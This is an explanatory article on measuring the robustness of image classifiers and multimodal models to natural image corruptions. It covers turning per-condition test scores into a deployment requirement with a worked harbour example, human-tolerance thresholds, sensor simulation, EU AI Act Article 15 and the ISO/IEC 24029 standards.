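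The number of questions also limits precision. At 35% accuracy, the 532 MMMU-Pro questions give a margin of about plus or minus four percentage points, though comparing the same questions before and after corruption narrows it. More detailed results require far more data. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025) covers 40 types of corruption and 34 capabilities, and testing each of the 1,360 combinations with 100 questions would take 136,000 answers per model.

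### Compressed models and models that reason

Phones and robots often run compressed models, which store each parameter with fewer bits. Erol tested whether this makes a model more sensitive to blur, using 100 images on which both a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the small SmolVLM2-500M had answered correctly. After a moderate blur, each model still answered correctly on 97. The 95% interval for the drop in accuracy is 0 to 7 points, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between the models.

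Erol then ran the uncompressed Qwen model on the same images. It scored 97 both before and after the blur, and Erol concludes that compression adds three points of sensitivity to blur. The selection of images could produce this result by itself. The images were chosen because the compressed model got them right, so its score could not rise, while the uncompressed model could gain on the three it had missed. Both models scored 97 on the blurred images. A fair test would select images without regard to either model's answers.

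Erol also cites MMRobustBench, a 2024 benchmark, for the finding that accuracy and robustness are only weakly correlated across 14 corruptions and seven question sets. The citation has no preprint number or journal, so the claim should carry little weight until someone checks it against the original.

Sun and colleagues applied 20 perturbations to the images in eight question sets to test whether models trained to reason at length handle damaged images better than the models they were built from. On the six general sets, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 63.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 79.9% to 66.1% for its reasoning version. These losses are somewhat inflated because one of the 20 perturbations removes the image altogether. Reasoning did little to recover what the vision network had missed. Across six such pairs of models, of the questions that both models answered correctly on clean images, an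 average of 91% were either still answered correctly by both or answered wrongly by both once the images were damaged.

The pattern was different when the picture stayed sharp but contained something irrelevant. An image generator added true but useless information, such as an extra label, to 506 pictures, and people checked that the right answer was still the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points on these pictures, while five reasoning models built from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. GPT-5 lost 3.6. Models mentioned the added information much more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Cameras in shops and streets will often capture posters, signs and labels unrelated to the question, and a test made only of blur, noise and weather would miss this failure.

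## Turning scores into a requirement for deployment

A company that plans to install a classifier needs to know how accurate it will be on images from a particular camera. An mCE or a leaderboard rank doesn't measure that, because the benchmark's builders chose the mix of images. The company needs what *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls a robustness claim, for example that a classifier keeps a specified minimum accuracy under Gaussian noise of a stated severity. An auditor can compare such a claim with test results and logs. Nobody can check the claim that a classifier is "robust to bad weather", because it specifies neither the severity of the weather nor a minimum accuracy.

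### Conditions, frequencies and limits

Getting from test scores to a claim of this kind takes five steps:

1. List the conditions the camera will meet.
2. Estimate how often each one occurs.
3. Set the lowest acceptable accuracy for each, according to what an error there would cost.
4. Test the classifier on enough images of each condition.
5. Report the results by condition, along with any conditions that the test left out.

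Engineers call the list in step 1 the operational design domain (ODD). *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses an ODD in a safety argument for a track detector. Two of the argument's goals are to show that the detector is sufficiently robust under the difficult conditions in the ODD and that a further analysis has found no unknown weaknesses. The argument leaves out attacks as irrelevant to this use, but only if a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application approves the written reasons.

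Suppose a harbour wants a camera to classify passing vessels. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Condition | Share of images (%) | Accuracy (%) | Contribution to accuracy (points) | Contribution to errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 68 | 95 | 64.6 | 3.4 |
| Low light | 20 | 90 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Blur | 10 | 80 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Fog | 2 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100 | | 91.8 | 8.2 |

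The expected accuracy is 91.8%. The plain average over the three perturbations is 76.7%, because it ignores clear images and gives fog the same weight as low light, even though low light is ten times as common. A buyer who took 76.7% as a forecast would expect nearly three times as many errors as will occur.

The weighted average, however, barely reflects accuracy in fog. If the classifier got every foggy image wrong, its expected accuracy would still be 90.6%, so a contract that required 90% overall would accept it. The average can also favour the wrong classifier. A classifier that raised accuracy in fog from 60% to 80% but lost one point on clear images would have an expected accuracy of 91.5%, slightly lower than the original's.

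A separate limit for fog makes sense if errors in fog do more harm than other errors. On a clear day the harbour's staff can look out of the window and correct a wrong label, but in fog they may have only the camera. If an error in fog does 20 times as much harm as any other, errors in fog account for about two-thirds of the total harm. Fog also comes in spells. Two per cent of a year is about seven days, and if those days are consecutive, the classifier will be wrong on four images in ten for a week.

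The harbour might therefore require 85% accuracy in fog, which is 25 points more than this classifier achieves. It could look for a better classifier, or take fog out of the ODD and switch to radar when visibility drops. With fog excluded, expected accuracy on the remaining images would be 92.4%, but the system would need a reliable way to detect fog.

A random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about 20 foggy ones for testing the fog limit. If the classifier got 12 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on foggy images would run from 36% to 81%. It is better to collect several hundred foggy images from many different days and apply the 2% weight afterwards.

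The weights are uncertain too. If fog made up 10% of images, at the expense of clear weather, expected accuracy would fall to 89.0%. A month of video from July might contain no fog, so several years of weather records are a better source for the weights. The table also assigns each image to one condition, although an image of a fast boat at dusk is both dark and blurred. Common combinations need their own rows.

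### Using human tolerance to set the range

"Fog" can mean anything from a light haze to a completely white image, so each limit also needs a range of strengths. Hu and colleagues base that range on human eyesight, arguing that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the classifier's either. They measure strength on the same 0-to-1 scale of visible change that VCR uses.

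They started with 50 image transformations from ImageNet-C and a software library. They used a published checklist of computer vision hazards to identify 45 that could lead to a dangerous failure. Of these, 31 could vary continuously. Many of the 31 corresponded to the same hazard, so they kept one per hazard, which left eight.

About 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether each one showed a car. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and changed images, and five people judged every image, for a total of 80,000 answers. No one saw two versions of the same photograph.

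Hu and colleagues sorted people's answers by how much the image had visibly changed, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find where accuracy dropped significantly below the level for the original images. A second threshold marks where people's answers began to differ from those for the originals more often than answers for barely changed images did.

| Transformation (ImageNet photographs) | Accuracy holds up to a visible change of | Answers stay the same up to |
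|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness.)

Most of these thresholds are very high, probably because "car or not" is an easy question. People who had to name the make of the car would need a clearer picture. Some of the estimates also look rough. For changes in contrast, the first threshold is far above the second on ImageNet photographs but well below it on CIFAR-10 images (0.63 versus 0.86). A threshold based on statistical significance also depends on the number of answers. With fewer answers, a larger drop goes undetected, which widens the tolerated range. Fixing the acceptable drop in advance, for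 instance at two points, would avoid this.

The thresholds lead to two requirements. For correctness-preservation, the classifier must be at least as accurate on images changed by up to the first threshold as on the originals. For prediction-preservation, which can be checked without labels, it must keep at least as large a share of its predictions on images changed by up to the second threshold as it does under the slightest changes.

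To check the first, the tester draws batches of images, changes each one by a random amount within the range, and computes the loss of accuracy Δ and its standard deviation σ. The classifier passes with 95% confidence if

Δ + 1.645σ ≤ 0

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, Δ was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061. The sum is 0.0145, so the network failed.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. They attribute this to training data that didn't cover the tolerated range, but the formula is also very strict. A classifier that was equally accurate on noisy and clean images would fail, because Δ would be 0 and σ above 0. With the σ measured for ResNet-50, a network would have to be a full percentage point more accurate on the noisy images to pass, which is impossible if it already classifies 99.5% of the clean ones correctly.

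The failures also differ greatly in size. Models tested on ImageNet photographs lost 0.1 to 0.5 points of accuracy, and those tested on CIFAR-10 lost 0.8 to 8.0. If σ was similar throughout, a requirement that allowed a two-point loss would have passed the first group and failed most of the second, which seems closer to what a buyer would want.

Prediction-preservation has a different weakness, because it compares each model with its own reference score under barely visible noise. Under Gaussian noise, a ResNeXt-101 kept 99.7% of its predictions, more than any of the other five models. It still ranked fifth of six, because its reference score was 99.8%, compared with 99.6% for most of the others. Hu and colleagues describe its predictions as inconsistent, which these figures don't support. A requirement relative to a model's own score should therefore include an absolute minimum.

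Human tolerance determines how strong a perturbation the classifier should withstand. The tester still needs frequency weights to account for how often perturbations of that strength occur. The thresholds apply only to images like those they were measured on. For frost, the accuracy threshold was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. The harbour would have to run its own experiment, with its own camera and with vessels instead of cars. It could then require the classifier to work in any fog in which a lookout can still identify a ship.

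### Simulating a particular camera

Filming every condition on the list may take a year, so a tester may want to simulate some of them first. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), open-source software from Kitware, simulates effects that arise before, during and after image capture. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* lists fog, atmospheric turbulence, sensor noise, limited resolution and lens distortion among them. The tester can also vary camera properties such as focal length and aperture. According to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, common augmentation libraries lack this kind of sensor-specific physics.

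Physical settings, such as focal length and distance, let a tester relate a score to equipment. A 10-metre boat at a distance of 2 kilometres forms an image 0.25 millimetres long behind a 50-millimetre lens. If the sensor's pixels are 5 micrometres wide, the boat spans 50 pixels, or 25 pixels with a 25-millimetre lens. A harbour operator could simulate both before deciding whether the cheaper lens is good enough. ImageNet-C's five levels of pixelation don't correspond to any particular lens or distance.

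Correct physics in the software doesn't guarantee that its images match those from a real camera. NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, last updated in February 2026, reports that the developers have verified the algorithms and confirmed that the results are reproducible, but are still comparing the output with real degraded images. It calls the perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for regulatory certification, as the only validation of a model, or to predict real-world performance precisely. One known limitation is that the software applies effects one after another, whereas in a real camera they occur together and interact.

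The harbour therefore shouldn't treat an accuracy of 60% in simulated fog as a measurement from the quay when calculating its weighted average. The simulation is more useful for deciding what to film. If accuracy hardly changes in simulated low light but falls sharply in simulated fog, the harbour should spend most of its filming budget on fog.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union will legally require robustness from high-risk AI systems, which include remote biometric identification and safety components of certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 separately covers unauthorised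 people who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and mentions adversarial examples.

This division roughly matches the one between natural perturbations and attacks, so accuracy under AutoAttack would be poor evidence of compliance with paragraph 4. The match is imperfect because paragraph 4's wording fits a failing sensor better than fog, which is not an error or fault in the ordinary sense. The general duty in paragraph 1 should cover both.

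Under paragraph 3, the supplier must declare the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. If the harbour's classifier counted as high-risk, its supplier could declare 95%, 91.8% or 76.7%, and each figure would be true under some metric. Paragraph 3 doesn't specify which conditions the figure must cover.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. High-risk systems placed on the market before these dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended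 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards. The European Commission describes these standards as voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty". A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

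Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that Article 15 sets only general objectives, without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. They want a provider to state which aspect of performance must remain stable and which perturbations it must withstand. To show how much the answers can differ, they compare two studies that used neural networks to detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of attack. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from China and tested it on X-rays from the United States, so neither test could replace the other.

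The three possible declarations for the harbour show that the criticism is accurate. But one article covering every kind of high-risk system could hardly specify an acceptable amount of motion blur. The more serious gap is in the standards, so Tamponi and colleagues propose standards for each field, with lists of relevant perturbations and a shared collection of test methods that providers can help update. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

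### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The main international standards on the subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods for proving that a network has a given property. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which include most of the tests an image classifier is likely to undergo. In June 2026, ISO listed Part 3 as a final draft awaiting formal approval.

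An earlier draft of Part 3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025, describes a procedure much like the harbour's five steps. The developer specifies the perturbations the system should withstand, including their variability and intensity, and justifies a threshold for each part of the domain. The tests must then cover each perturbation separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations.

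The draft also applies after testing. If engineers change the network's numerical precision to fit a particular chip, they should check that it still meets its thresholds. Once the system is in use, the operator must regularly collect representative data and repeat the assessment, more often where the risk is higher. The draft treats a change in the proportions of different inputs as a robustness problem. In its example, the developers of a speech recogniser expect equal numbers of men and women, and its performance changes when 80% of the speakers are men. Similarly, the harbour's 91.8% would stop being valid if fog became more common.

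The draft standard answers part of the criticism in *Lost in Vagueness*, which appeared a month earlier. A developer who followed the draft would have to write down perturbations, strengths and thresholds that an auditor could check. But the developer would still choose the thresholds, so a weak limit with a plausible justification might pass. Compliance with the final standard would show that the developer had followed a sound procedure, and the buyer would still have to judge whether 60% accuracy in fog is enough.

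### What a robustness report should contain

The table lists what a buyer should ask for, with invented entries for the harbour.

| Item | What to state | Entry for the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the perturbations | real images, or the software and version that made them | photographs from the harbour's own camera |
| Strength | a physical unit or a measured visible change | fog with visibility from 200 to 1,000 metres |
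| Training exposure | whether the training images included these perturbations | 3,000 foggy images from another harbour |
| Clean accuracy | accuracy on unperturbed images of the same subjects | 95% |
| Score for each perturbation | the separate results behind any average | low light 90%, blur 80%, fog 60% |
| Uncertainty | an interval and the number of independent images | fog: 56% to 64%, from 600 images of different vessels |
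| Weights | the frequencies, their source and the reason for any separate limit | five years of weather records; 85% required in fog because staff cannot check by eye |
| Omissions | conditions that nobody tested | snow; fog at night |

Each entry prevents a particular mistake. If a classifier scores 60% in fog, fog has lowered its accuracy by 35 points if clean accuracy is 95%, but by only 2 points if clean accuracy is 62%. If the fog's strength is not specified, a supplier can meet any limit by testing in thin mist. If the developer trained on images from the same foggy mornings as the test, the classifier may score lower in fog the next winter.

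A supplier has less reason to fill in the last row than any other, so a buyer may have to check the report against their own list of conditions. A harbour that gets snow every January would need a snow test, or a plan to run without the camera when it snows, before relying on the 91.8%.
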